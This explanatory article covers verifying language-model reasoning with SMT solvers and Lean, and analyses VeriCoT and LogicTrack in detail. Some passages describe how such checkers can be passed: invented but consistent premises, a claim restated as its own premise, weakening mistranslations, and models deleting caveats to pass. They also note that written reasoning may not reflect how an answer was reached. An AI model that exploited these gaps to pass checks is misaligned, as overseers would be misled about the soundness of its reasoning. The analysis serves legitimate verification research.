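# Checking language-model reasoning against axioms and rules of logical consistency

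## What a logical check of a model's reasoning involves

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Before answering a difficult question, it usually writes out its reasoning in ordinary language. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. One way to check the reasoning before relying on the answer is to translate the steps into a formal language, in which every expression has a single fixed meaning, and have another program check whether each step follows from what came before it.

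The idea is older than language models. Researchers were applying formal inference to English sentences in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025). Earlier methods for translating text into formal language mostly worked for only one subject or one target language. Language models are far less restricted, but this makes their translations harder to verify.

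### One refund rule and three replies

Suppose a shop gives a full refund to anyone who returns an item within 30 days and has the receipt. Dana brings back a kettle after 12 days, receipt in hand, and asks the shop's chatbot what will happen. It might reply in any of these ways:

- "You will get a full refund."
- "You will not get a full refund."
- "The money will go back to your card."

The refund rule is an axiom, a statement accepted as given for the check, whether or not it is fair or wise. The facts about Dana's kettle are premises, statements that support a particular step. Premises can come from the source text, earlier steps or common knowledge, and an axiom also serves as a premise whenever a step relies on it.

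The premises entail the promise of a refund, meaning that the promise is true in every case in which all the premises are true. They contradict the refusal. The reply about the card is consistent with the premises, meaning that it and the premises can all be true together, but the premises do not entail it. The rule does not specify how the shop pays, so Dana might get her money on the card or in cash. A chatbot that gives this reply has therefore told Dana something for which the rule gives no grounds, even though the reply does not contradict the premises.

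In "every case", a case is an assignment of true or false to each basic statement, as defined in the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' lecture notes *Propositional Logic*. The three statements that Dana returned the kettle in time, that she has the receipt, and that she gets a refund have eight possible assignments. The facts about Dana leave two, which differ on whether she gets the refund, and the rule eliminates the one in which she does not. She gets the refund in the only remaining case, so the entailment holds.

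### Testing entailment by searching for an exception

Listing cases soon becomes hopeless. With n basic statements there are 2ⁿ of them, and 50 statements already give more than a quadrillion. Solvers use better methods, and they start by turning the question around. They take the premises, add the negation of the conclusion, and ask whether everything on the list can still be true. The lecture notes state the principle in one line:

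N ⊨ F if and only if N ∪ {¬F} is unsatisfiable.

Here N is the set of premises, F is the conclusion, ⊨ means "entails" and ¬ means "not". A set is unsatisfiable when no case makes all of its members true. The principle follows from the definition of entailment, which says that N entails F when no case makes all the premises true and F false. Any such case would satisfy the premises together with ¬F, so N entails F if adding ¬F to the premises gives an unsatisfiable set. Logicians call proving entailment this way proof by refutation.

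For Dana, the solver assumes that she gets no refund. But she came back after 12 days with a receipt, so the rule gives her one. This contradicts the assumption, and the solver reports that the list is unsatisfiable. For the reply about the card, the solver assumes that the money does not go to the card and finds no contradiction, because every premise is still true if Dana gets cash. That case is a counterexample, which a person can read to see what the rule does not specify.

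A second query adds the claim itself instead of its negation. Together, the two results show whether the premises entail the claim, contradict it, or leave it open.

| Can the premises and the claim all be true? | Can the premises and the claim's negation all be true? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The premises entail the claim |
| No | Yes | The premises contradict the claim |
| Yes | Yes | The claim is consistent with the premises, which do not entail it |
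| No | No | The premises contradict one another |

The bottom row is the dangerous one because the entailment test alone does not detect contradictory premises. Suppose the shop also has a rule that sale items never get a refund, and the kettle was on sale. The premises now imply both that Dana gets a refund and that she does not, so they cannot all be true, and adding another statement cannot change that. A solver that runs only the entailment test will therefore find no counterexample to any conclusion. It will confirm that Dana gets a refund, that she does not, and any unrelated claim it is given.

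In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) attributes the argument for this to William of Soissons, in the twelfth century. Suppose the premises state both that Dana gets a refund and that she does not. From the first, it follows that she gets a refund or a car. Since she does not get a refund, she must get the car. A proof that succeeds only because its premises cannot all be true is called vacuous. According to the same entry, large stores of information often contain hidden contradictions, through typing mistakes or because the entries come from several sources, and these can produce spurious answers. Some logicians respond with paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction no longer entails everything. Standard solvers use classical logic, so a careful system checks that the premises can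 all be true before accepting any proof from them.

### SMT solvers and Lean

The argument about the kettle used the fact that 12 is less than 30. Pure logic doesn't include facts about numbers, but an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can use them because it combines logic with theories that fix the meaning of symbols such as + and ≤. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method with a puzzle. In 10 years Alice will be twice as old as Bob is now, and in 22 years Bob will be twice as old as Alice is now. The user enters two equations, and the solver reports that they are satisfiable, with Alice aged 18 and Bob aged 14. Z3, which Microsoft developed, is a widely used SMT solver.

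The solver treats words outside the built-in theories as bare names, so the formulas would work just as well if a refund were called something else. This makes the solver stricter than a human reader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives the example of the step from "x is water" to "x is H2O". Many philosophers hold that the premise could not be true without the conclusion, but a solver would reject the step because "water" and "H2O" are unrelated symbols until someone adds the chemistry as a premise.

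When the answer is "unsatisfiable", some solvers also return the statements that conflict, along with a proof that a separate program can check. In Dana's case, the conflicting statements are the rule, the facts about her return and the assumption that she gets nothing, so a reader can see which rule decided the matter. A solver may also answer "unknown". Statements about every customer or some customer can make a problem much harder, and in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can settle all problems of this kind. A solver may also run out of time. The designers of a checking system have to decide how to handle these cases, and treating "unknown" as a pass would let through reasoning that hasn't been verified.

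Lean is a proof assistant that combines a formal language with a trusted program, the kernel, that accepts only valid proofs. It suits mathematics, where definitions rest on other definitions and a single argument may have to cover infinitely many numbers. A person, a model or one of Lean's automated routines supplies the proof, and the kernel checks every inference in it. The kernel is small so that people have less code to trust, as the guide *What is the kernel?* explains. Lean's developers (2026) also list several independent kernels, because if two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the developers fixed such a bug in July that could have let a false theorem through.

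A failure also means different things in different tools. If Z3 finds a counterexample, the conclusion does not follow from the formulas it received. If a proof attempt fails in Lean, the theorem may still be true. For a refund policy with a few dozen rules and some dates, an SMT solver is the natural choice because no one has to write a proof. Lean is usually the better choice for a theorem about all prime numbers. Mensfelt and colleagues say that, in general, the chosen language must be able to express everything relevant in the text and must come with tools that can verify the properties of interest.

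### Three stages, of which the proof covers one

Every system of this kind translates the text into formulas, decides something about the formulas, and reports the verdict in words. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, call these stages formalizing, deciding and narrating. For Dana's kettle, the translation might look like this:

```
∀x (days(x) ≤ 30 ∧ receipt(x) → refund(x))
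days(kettle) = 12
receipt(kettle)
Conclusion to test: refund(kettle)
```

The first line is the rule that for every item x, if the customer returns x within 30 days and has a receipt for x, then the customer gets a refund for x. The solver then produces a proof that concerns only these four lines. If the translator had typed 3 instead of 30, the solver would have correctly found that the formulas do not entail a refund, and its result would not have revealed the typing error.

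This translation is called formalization, or autoformalization when a machine does it, today usually a language model. Mensfelt and colleagues define it relative to a criterion of equivalence, which is a standard for when a formula and a sentence mean the same thing. No program can apply such a standard directly, because the meaning of ordinary language is ambiguous and depends on context, so in practice people use a computable test that approximates it. A faithful formalization matches the meaning of the original text, including any errors. The main weakness of the approach is that models often produce unfaithful formalizations.

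The reporting stage lies outside the proof as well. A correct verdict can be misreported to the person who reads the answer.

### From whole problems to a model's own steps

The current methods grew out of systems that researchers built in 2023 to get more right answers from models that reasoned badly. In *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), the model translated the whole problem into formulas, and a solver chosen for the type of problem did the reasoning. A puzzle about the order of five books on a shelf went to a constraint solver, and logic puzzles from law-school admission tests went to Z3. If the solver returned an error message, the model used it to revise its formulas. Over five sets of problems, the system improved on the same models' direct answers by an average of 39.2%, and on their chain-of-thought answers by 18.4%. Pan and colleagues noted that the reasoning is guaranteed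 as long as the problem is formulated correctly.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *SatLM* that this division of labor should help because a list of a problem's constraints stays closer to the problem's wording than a plan for solving it does, and so should be easier for a model to get right. On arithmetic word problems that call for systems of equations, accuracy was 46.5% with chain of thought and 69.4% when the model wrote constraints for Z3. The solver could also detect when the constraints conflicted or allowed more than one solution, and the system could then decline to answer.

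Results were more mixed on natural prose. In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) had a model translate each problem into logical formulas ten times, ran each translation through a theorem prover that returns "true", "false" or "uncertain", and took the majority answer. With GPT-4, this method scored 98.3% on a set of machine-generated puzzles. On problems that experts had written in more natural language, it scored 72.5%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4's chain of thought, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some errors occurred because facts had been left out as too obvious to state. In one problem, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry had read *Walden*. The prover could not conclude that Harry had gained knowledge, because the formulas did not include the fact that Harry was a person.

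These systems replaced the model's reasoning instead of checking it. That works when the whole problem can be written as formulas at the start, as a logic puzzle can, but a question about tax law or a medical abstract often depends on background knowledge that nobody has written down. Later systems therefore kept the model's argument and tested it piece by piece. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) formalizes each step of a chain of thought and looks for premises in the source text or in common knowledge that would entail it. *LogicTrack* (2026) runs the check during the reasoning, while the model can still go back and try another step.

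### Valid steps, true steps and correct answers

Researchers could judge the systems of 2023 by their final answers. When researchers check individual steps, "right" can mean several things. A step is valid if its premises entail it, and true if what it states is the case. The final answer can be correct even when some steps are neither valid nor true.

Feng and colleagues give the example of a benefit for children under 21 who live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his father, and the question is whether he qualifies in 2023. A model might write that Charlie is at most 15 that year. He actually turns 18, but both ages are under 21, so the model still correctly concludes that he qualifies. Anyone who graded only the answer would miss the mistake.

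A valid step can also rest on a made-up premise. If a chatbot invents a rule that the shop refunds every kettle, whatever its age, and tells Dana that she will therefore get her money, the conclusion follows and happens to be correct. A solver would accept the invented rule, just as it would accept "the sky is purple" (an example from Feng and colleagues) if a step needed it. Validity guarantees a true conclusion only when the premises are true, so the premises have to be checked separately, either against a source document or by a person or a model judge (a language model that assesses the premises itself).

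An invalid step can also reach a true conclusion. Suppose Omar got a refund, and a model infers that he must have returned his item within 30 days. The rule covers people who return things on time but leaves open whether the shop makes exceptions for others, so the step is invalid even if its conclusion is true. Logicians call this the fallacy of the converse, and Olausson and colleagues found GPT-4 committing it in a problem about student visas.

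These judgments apply to the argument the model wrote, not to how it arrived at its answer. In earlier experiments that Huang and Deng review, models often gave the same answer after researchers had cut the written reasoning short or corrupted it. This suggests that a chain of thought could pass every logical check and still have had little effect on the answer.

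## How VeriCoT checks each step of an explanation with a logic solver

VeriCoT tests a finished chain of thought one step at a time, whereas *LogicTrack* tests each step before the model writes the next. Feng and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and Amazon Web Services designed it for subjects such as law and medicine, where arguments usually depend on unstated facts. When a step does not follow from what came before, VeriCoT asks a language model for premises that would make it follow. This lets it accept sound arguments that leave out obvious premises, but it can also let unsound arguments pass.

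### Explanation-Refiner, the closest predecessor

Quan, Valentino and colleagues had already built a system that checks short explanations of why one sentence implies another (*Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, 2024). In one example, the premise is that a smiling woman is playing the violin in front of a turquoise background, and the conclusion is that a woman is playing an instrument. The explanation connecting them is that a violin is an instrument.

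In Explanation-Refiner, a language model turns each sentence of the explanation into an axiom for Isabelle, a proof assistant comparable to Lean, and drafts a proof. If the proof fails, the model receives the failed step and rewrites the explanation, for up to ten rounds. With GPT-4, the share of explanations that Isabelle accepted rose from 36% to 84% when explanations had one sentence, and from 12% to 55% on science questions that typically needed two. On a set with up to 16 sentences per explanation, it rose from 2% to 37%. The low starting figures often came from syntax errors in the formulas, so part of the gain reflects better translation rather than better explanations. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) presents a later system that reduced the average number of rounds on the two-sentence set from 4.31 to 3.0.

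Isabelle doesn't check whether axioms are true, so Quan and colleagues also had people read the rewritten explanations. On the two-sentence set, 1.82% of GPT-4's explanations contained a false sentence, and on the other two sets none did. Most of the errors were overgeneralizations, such as the claim that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is false of snakes. A few explanations just restated the premise and the conclusion. These rates are low, but for the science questions the researchers had built each conclusion from the correct answer, so the model only had to find reasons for something true. A chain of thought can also reach a false conclusion, and a checker should not supply reasons for it.

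### The order of the checks

VeriCoT first splits the model's text into steps. It keeps a growing list of established statements, here called E, which contains the premises it has accepted and the steps it has already processed. For each new step, it does the following:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula F in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers. It starts with the names that earlier steps introduced, so that Charlie remains the same symbol throughout. If it needs a new name, it declares one and tries again, up to three times.
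2. Z3 tests whether E entails ¬F, which would mean that the step contradicts what came before.
3. Z3 tests whether E entails F. If so, F joins the list and VeriCoT moves on.
4. If E entails neither, a language model proposes premises in ordinary language, drawn from the question, the source document or common sense. VeriCoT translates them, drops any that conflict with E, joins the rest into a formula P, and tests whether E and P together entail F.
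5. Optionally, a model judge assesses the premises. For a premise from the source, it decides whether the source supports it. For a commonsense premise, it decides only whether the premise is acceptable in context.

VeriCoT gives each failed step one of three labels. A step is "untranslatable" if the model cannot express it in the part of SMT-LIB that VeriCoT supports, or if syntax errors persist. It is a "contradiction" if the established statements entail its negation. It is "ungrounded" if VeriCoT finds no consistent premises that would entail it. An argument passes only if all of its steps do. VeriCoT continues checking after a failure so that its report also covers the later steps.

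VeriCoT tests each step for contradiction only against what it has formalized so far, so the label "ungrounded" can mean either that the source text doesn't address a claim or that it contradicts it. In a logic puzzle from the paper, the source states that the mouse eats the tiger and that the rabbit eats the dog. The model claimed in one step that nothing eats anything, except that the mouse eats the tiger. The sentence about the rabbit refutes this, but VeriCoT had not formalized that sentence when it ran the test, so it labeled the step "ungrounded".

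### Charlie's benefit in formulas

The earlier example shows the whole procedure. Charlie was born in 2005, and the benefit is for children under 21. The model's argument has four steps, F1 to F4, and VeriCoT adds premises for the first three. In the formulas, Bob is Charlie's father, and WithParent(x) is shorthand for "x lives with someone who is a parent of x".

```
F1: birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie)
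P1: the same formula as F1, taken from the question

F2: age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18
P2: ∀x,y (age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x))

F3: ∀x (WithParent(x) ∧ age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 → Qualifies(x))
P3: ∀x (WithParent(x) ∧ age(x, 2023) < 21 → Qualifies(x))

F4: Qualifies(charlie)
```

E starts empty and entails nothing about Charlie, so VeriCoT takes P1 from the question. The second step states that Charlie is at most 18. E contains his year of birth but nothing that connects birth years with ages, so the model proposes the common-sense premise P2, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, F2 follows.

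In the third step, the model wrote that a child aged 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. The source document sets the limit at under 21, which VeriCoT formalizes as P3. Anyone 18 or younger is also under 21, so P3 entails F3. The conclusion F4 then follows from E without any new premise.

Feng and colleagues write that if the model had put "at most 15" in the second step, VeriCoT would report an inconsistency because P2 contradicts the claim, but these formulas don't contradict each other. P2 is age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18, and the mistaken step is age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 15. If Charlie were 10, both would be true, so they are consistent. If he were 18, P2 would be true and the step false, so P2 does not entail the step. VeriCoT should therefore label the step "ungrounded" unless it finds further support.

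A contradiction would require a premise that limits Charlie's age from below. The following one would do:

∀x,y (age(x, y) ≥ y − birthYear(x) − 1)

This makes Charlie at least 17, which rules out "at most 15". But even with this premise available, the algorithm in the paper would report "ungrounded", because it tests for contradiction before it generates premises, and E contains nothing about ages at the second step. It would find the contradiction only if an earlier step had introduced the rule.

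The label affects how the model corrects an argument that the system sends back. A "contradiction" label indicates that the claim is wrong. If the system labels a false claim "ungrounded" instead, the model may look for better support for it.

### How often arguments pass, and how often they are right

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on three sets of questions, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, for the language tasks. ProofWriter contains artificial puzzles like the one about the mouse. BioASQ contains biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA contains questions about how tax statutes apply to particular cases. The last two rows of the table are derived from figures in the paper.

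| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 400 | 340 | 367 |
| Arguments that pass | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Correct answers among arguments that pass (precision) | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Correct answers among all arguments (task accuracy) | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Correct answers among arguments that fail | 61% | 80% | 79% |
| Correct answers whose argument passes (recall) | 56% | 26% | 17% |

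Precision here is the share of arguments passing the check that reach the correct final answer, so a passing argument counts as a success even if it reaches that answer through a bad step. None of these figures measures how well VeriCoT's labels agree with human judgments of individual steps.

On ProofWriter, a pass is informative, because answers with a passing argument were right 94% of the time and the others 61%. On BioASQ, the gain over task accuracy is about three points. Only about 86 arguments passed, so the gain would have disappeared if two or three of their correct answers had been wrong. Answers whose arguments failed were still right about 80% of the time, so a BioASQ user would learn little from the verdict. SARA falls between the two, with a gain of seven points on about 56 passing arguments.

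About one in six passing arguments on BioASQ had an answer marked wrong. If the premises are true, the translation is faithful and every step follows, the conclusion must be true. So in each of these cases, a premise was false, a translation changed the meaning, or the reference answer was mistaken.

The researchers also ran Explanation-Refiner on the same questions, treating the steps as the explanation and the model's answer as the conclusion. It passed 14.8% of arguments on ProofWriter, 1.5% on BioASQ and 6.8% on SARA. A simpler method, which translated the steps directly into SMT-LIB, passed between 4.8% and 10.0%. VeriCoT passed more arguments than either method, but its passes were not always the most reliable. The simpler method had higher precision than VeriCoT on ProofWriter (96.1%) and SARA (94.1%), and Explanation-Refiner also had higher precision than VeriCoT on SARA (92.0%).

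Most of VeriCoT's passes depend on the premises it adds. With premise generation switched off, the pass rate fell from 45.2% to 3.3% on ProofWriter, from 25.3% to 2.9% on BioASQ, and from 15.2% to 0.6% (about two of 367 arguments) on SARA. This ablation removes both the premises drawn from the source document and those drawn from common sense, so it doesn't show how much each kind contributes.

### What added premises can excuse

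Many of these additions are harmless. In the problem about Harry and *Walden*, a prover failed because no formula stated that Harry was a person, and a premise generator could have supplied that fact. People routinely leave out such facts, and a checker that required them to be stated would reject nearly every argument.

The solver puts almost no limit on which premises the generator may add. If E neither entails nor contradicts a step F, the generator can propose F itself as the premise. Both logical tests then succeed, because F is consistent with E and, together with E, trivially entails F. This happens in Charlie's first step, where P1 is identical to F1. That premise is legitimate because the question states these facts, but "Charlie is at most 15" would pass the same tests.

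The solver alone can therefore reject a translated step only when the step contradicts something already established. VeriCoT labels a step "ungrounded" because the language model did not propose a strong enough premise, although a consistent one always exists.

The generator need not be so blatant. Omar got a refund, and a model wrongly concluded that he must have returned his item within 30 days. If the generator adds that the shop gives refunds only for returns within 30 days, the step becomes valid. The new rule sounds like store policy and conflicts with nothing, but the shop never made it. A person who reads VeriCoT's list of premises could notice this, and that is a real advantage over an argument with hidden assumptions. An automated system has only the model judge to notice it. (A similar problem arises in proof assistants when a model writes its own axioms.)

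Feng and colleagues asked model judges to score the premises:

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source premises that the source supports | 96.4% | 87.3% | 93.5% |
| Commonsense premises that are acceptable | 90.5% | 93.0% | 83.9% |
| Commonsense premises that the step needs | 77.4% | 81.1% | 77.0% |

The researchers call this high quality. It is fairly high for single premises, but an argument usually needs several. If errors were independent, three commonsense premises on SARA would all be acceptable only 59% of the time. The scores also come from language models, so an error that the generator and the judge both tend to make would not lower the scores.

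One of the paper's tax cases shows how a premise can be exempt from the stricter test. Alice paid Bob $3,200 for agricultural labor, and the question is whether a certain section of the statute applies. The source text states that the section "applies to agricultural labor". To apply it to Bob, VeriCoT added the premise that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labor, and labeled it common sense. This premise decides the case, but because of its label, a judge would have to find it acceptable without having to trace it to the statute. The answer was correct here, but a similar premise might omit exceptions in another statute.

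A mistranslation can also let a step pass without its claim being verified. In the mouse puzzle, for which Feng and colleagues print the formulas, the final step asserts that the mouse visits the rabbit, but it is translated as a weaker claim: if the mouse is big and big things visit the rabbit, then the mouse visits the rabbit. This is true in every possible case, so it would pass with no premises. The conclusion does follow from the puzzle, but the pass recorded for that step did not establish it.

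The paper is explicit about this limit. VeriCoT can prove that the formalized argument follows from the premises it inferred, but, as Feng and colleagues put it, "it cannot guarantee that the NL CoT or the premises are correct". ("NL CoT" is the chain of thought in natural language.)

*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats gaps more strictly, reporting a missing premise as a defect instead of adding it and passing the step. It also tries to distinguish bad reasoning from bad translation. It translates each step twice, separately, and compares the results. If an apparent error disappears after a small rewrite that still fits the text, it attributes the error to the translation. The drawback of reporting missing premises is that someone has to decide which ones matter. For example, a missing refund rule makes an argument suspect, but a missing "Harry is a person" does not.

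### Sending failed arguments back for repair

VeriCoT can also send a failed argument back to the model with the formulas, the added premises and the errors, and ask for a new version. The following figures are for feedback from the solver without the model judge.

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, before and after | 45.2% → 60.1% | 25.3% → 33.4% | 15.2% → 25.2% |
| Precision, before and after | 94.1% → 90.1% | 84.3% → 86.3% | 87.0% → 85.5% |
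| Task accuracy, before and after | 75.8% → 74.1% | 81.4% → 82.0% | 80.0% → 81.4% |

Revision raised the pass rate by 11 points on average but hardly changed accuracy, so it mostly made the arguments easier to verify. Adding the judge's assessments made little difference. It raised the pass rate on BioASQ to 36.9% but lowered it on SARA to 23.0%. Across the three sets, revision reduced ungrounded and contradictory steps, while the rate of translation failures stayed about the same.

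On ProofWriter, arguments that pass after revision are less likely to have the right answer than those that pass at the first attempt. Only failed arguments go back to the model, so the additional passes come from revised ones. Revision raised the pass rate by 14.9 percentage points and the share of arguments that both passed and had the right answer by 11.6 points. About 78% of the newly passing arguments therefore had the right answer, compared with 94% of those that passed at the first attempt. BioASQ does not show this drop, but fewer than 30 additional arguments passed there.

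The pass rate rose most in the version without premise generation, from 3.3% to 30.7% on ProofWriter and from 2.9% to 29.7% on BioASQ. The model probably responded by writing the missing premises into its argument. In that version, a step that states a premise only has to be consistent with the rest, so adding such steps is an easy way to pass.

The three repairs that the paper describes in detail differ in quality. In the puzzle about the mouse, the model improved its argument by dropping the false and unnecessary claim that nothing else eats anything.

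In the tax case, the step that failed was a caveat that there "might be jurisdictional implications", because Alice is an American employer and the excerpt of the statute had no information about geographical limits. VeriCoT could not translate "might", so it labeled the step "untranslatable". After the model deleted the step, its explanation passed. The answer did not depend on the caveat, but a lawyer might well want to read it. If a system rewards arguments that fit into formulas, a model will learn early to leave out expressions of doubt.

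The question in the BioASQ case is whether connexin hemichannels, a type of pore in cell membranes, can deliver drugs, and the reference answer is yes. VeriCoT found a contradiction because the pores admit only molecules up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), but in the final step therapeutic macromolecules, which are heavier, pass through them. The model's original conclusion mentioned only "therapeutic molecules". The system added the word "macromolecules" when it split the text into steps, so this rewriting at least partly caused the conflict.

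The revised argument relies on Cx43, a particular connexin channel that the source describes as permeable to both small molecules and macromolecules. It passes, but its premises fit together badly:

- Cx43 channels admit all macromolecules.
- Macromolecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons.
- Connexin hemichannels admit nothing heavier than 1,000 daltons.
- Every Cx43 channel is a connexin hemichannel.

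If a Cx43 channel exists, these formulas can all be true only if no macromolecules exist. The solver finds no contradiction because no formula states that macromolecules exist. The last step also has a gap. It asserts that some Cx43 channel can deliver drugs, but no printed premise states that such a channel exists. The printed formulas therefore do not entail the step, even though Feng and colleagues list it as a pass.

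In *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) later tested whether VeriCoT improves models' accuracy, comparing it with their own method on 200 problems from each data set and averaging over five runs. On ProofWriter, VeriCoT raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 74.0% with plain chain of thought to 80.6%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 72.5% to 80.1%. On FOLIO, whose logic problems have longer sentences and unstated commonsense assumptions, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.5% to 66.2% and DeepSeek-R1's from 68.0% to 64.4%, though a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, gained slightly. Wang and colleagues had a competing method to promote, but their results agree with the original ones, in which VeriCoT's verdicts were most useful on artificial puzzles.

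### Training on arguments that pass

Feng and colleagues also used VeriCoT to select training data for Qwen2.5-7B. They collected about 1,200 arguments written by Claude and trained the model either on a random selection or on arguments that had passed both the solver and the model judge. They then applied direct preference optimization to about 900 pairs of arguments, training the model to prefer the argument that had passed over the one that had failed.

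| Training | BioASQ: pass rate | BioASQ: accuracy | ProofWriter: pass rate | ProofWriter: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 77.4% | 21.8% | 47.5% |
| Random arguments | 22.9% | 78.5% | 24.6% | 47.3% |
| Verified arguments | 22.9% | 79.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| Verified arguments, then pairs | 26.8% | 79.4% | 27.8% | 51.8% |

Training on verified arguments instead of random ones improved the model's accuracy by 1.2 points on BioASQ and 3.8 on ProofWriter, but did not make its own arguments more likely to pass verification. The researchers attribute the improvement to the verified set containing more correct answers. If that is the whole reason, anyone with an answer key could get the same benefit without a solver, and VeriCoT would be useful mainly where no answer key exists. Training on pairs raised pass rates by about four points but barely changed accuracy.

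The conference version of the paper adds a more direct comparison using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs. Feng and colleagues rewarded the model either for correct answers alone or for correct answers and a pass from VeriCoT. Adding the VeriCoT reward raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6% on BioASQ and from 58.5% to 59.5% on ProofWriter. These runs lasted only four training steps, as the researchers warn in the table, so differences of about one point are weak evidence that rewarding verified reasoning improves answers.

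## How LogicTrack checks steps while the model is still reasoning

An error in the second step may have affected all the later ones before VeriCoT begins its checks, and the user may already have read them. Jingyu Hu and colleagues, at the University of Bristol and King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, built *LogicTrack* to catch such an error at the step where it occurs. If a step's score is too low, the model receives feedback and rewrites the step.

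### Scoring a single step

The model has to write every step in three parts. The context lists the premises the step uses, taken from the problem or from earlier conclusions. The explanation adds anything else the step relies on, such as "a father is a parent". The conclusion states the new claim. Unlike VeriCoT, LogicTrack relies on the model to state implicit premises in advance. Under the prompt's rules, explanations may only link words, such as through synonyms and definitions, and may not fill logical gaps.

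GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, translates the three parts into SMT-LIB. Z3 then tests whether the context and the explanation together entail the conclusion. The step gets this score:

score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verdict

Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Fidelity is 1 if the premises come from the problem, any commonsense assumptions are acceptable, and all of them can be true together. Otherwise it is 0. The verdict is 1 if the premises entail the conclusion, and 0 if they contradict it or if the translation still has syntax errors after several attempts. If the solver finds neither entailment nor contradiction, the verdict is α, a partial credit between 0 and 1.

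Hu and colleagues do not report λ or α, so suppose that both are 0.5. In one step, a model cites the refund rule, Dana's 12 days and her receipt, and concludes that she gets a full refund. The premises are in order and entail the conclusion:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

The threshold is 0.8, so LogicTrack keeps the step. In the next step, the model concludes from the same premises that the money will go back to Dana's card. The premises are still in order, but they leave this open:

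0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

LogicTrack rejects the step, but with α at 0.6 the step would have scored 0.8 and passed. Hu and colleagues justify the partial credit because the solver may be unable to verify a correct step. But their formula has no separate score for a step whose premises can be shown neither to prove nor to refute its conclusion, so a non sequitur seems to earn the same credit. Whether such steps pass depends on the two unreported numbers.

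The model can rewrite a rejected step up to twice. If both rewrites fail, LogicTrack keeps the version with the highest score, so a finished chain can contain steps that failed the check, and later steps can depend on them. LogicTrack also requires an average score of at least 0.5 over the chain so far. This requirement matters only after LogicTrack has kept a failed step, because every other step has scored at least 0.8.

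GPT-4o-mini also judges the assumptions, with instructions to be lenient and flag only direct conflicts with the problem. The invented store policy that let the faulty inference about Omar pass doesn't conflict with anything in the problem, so it could pass this check too.

### Results on eight benchmarks

Hu and colleagues tested seven small or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025 on roughly 1,250 questions from eight benchmarks, including ProofWriter, FOLIO, SARA and LogiQA (reading-comprehension questions from Chinese civil-service exams). The baseline used the same prompt without the checks. Each cell shows the result without LogicTrack, then with it.

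| Model | Accuracy | Unverified steps | Right answer with every step verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 81.0% → 81.1% | 62.7% → 54.8% | 19.4% → 27.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% → 78.5% | 37.3% → 19.0% | 21.5% → 46.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5% → 70.4% | 38.3% → 25.7% | 26.1% → 39.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% → 56.8% | 41.7% → 18.7% | 9.2% → 32.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.6% → 52.8% | 37.9% → 24.8% | 18.4% → 29.8% |
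| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3% → 70.6% | 47.4% → 30.7% | 16.3% → 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.0% → 75.1% | 42.1% → 26.9% | 23.8% → 41.4% |

Average accuracy rose for every model, though usually by only a few points. The share of unverified steps fell much further, but the search selects steps that pass a solver check, and the researchers also used a solver check to count the unverified ones. The drop therefore shows that the search works, but not that an independent reader would find the steps sounder.

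The averages also hide many cases where results got worse. Across the 56 combinations of seven models and eight benchmarks, the share of unverified steps fell in 52, while accuracy rose in 29, stayed the same in 9 and fell in 18. In 17 of those 18, the share of unverified steps fell too. On QASC, a set of science questions, Llama's share of unverified steps fell from 44.65% to 16.30%, but its accuracy fell from 84.93% to 75.34%. With Gemini, the search sometimes failed to reduce the share of unverified steps, which rose from 55.04% to 68.36% on SARA.

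### Why verified steps can lead to wrong answers

On LogiQA, the share of GPT-4o-mini's steps that were unverified fell from 46.26% to 16.05%, but its accuracy also fell, from 61.93% to 54.55%. The percentages fit a test set of 176 questions, which would mean 13 fewer right answers. With so few questions, chance could produce that drop. But other figures in the paper suggest that passing the check was only weakly related to being right on this benchmark.

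Hu and colleagues also report an accuracy score that weights each right answer by its share of verified steps. The last two columns show the average share of verified steps in right and in wrong answers for GPT-4o-mini with LogicTrack, calculated from this score.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, without and with LogicTrack | Verified steps in right answers | Verified steps in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
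| ProofWriter | 54.3% → 79.9% | 80% | 61% |
| SARA | 60.3% → 73.2% | 90% | 87% |
| FOLIO | 69.0% → 74.1% | 81% | 79% |
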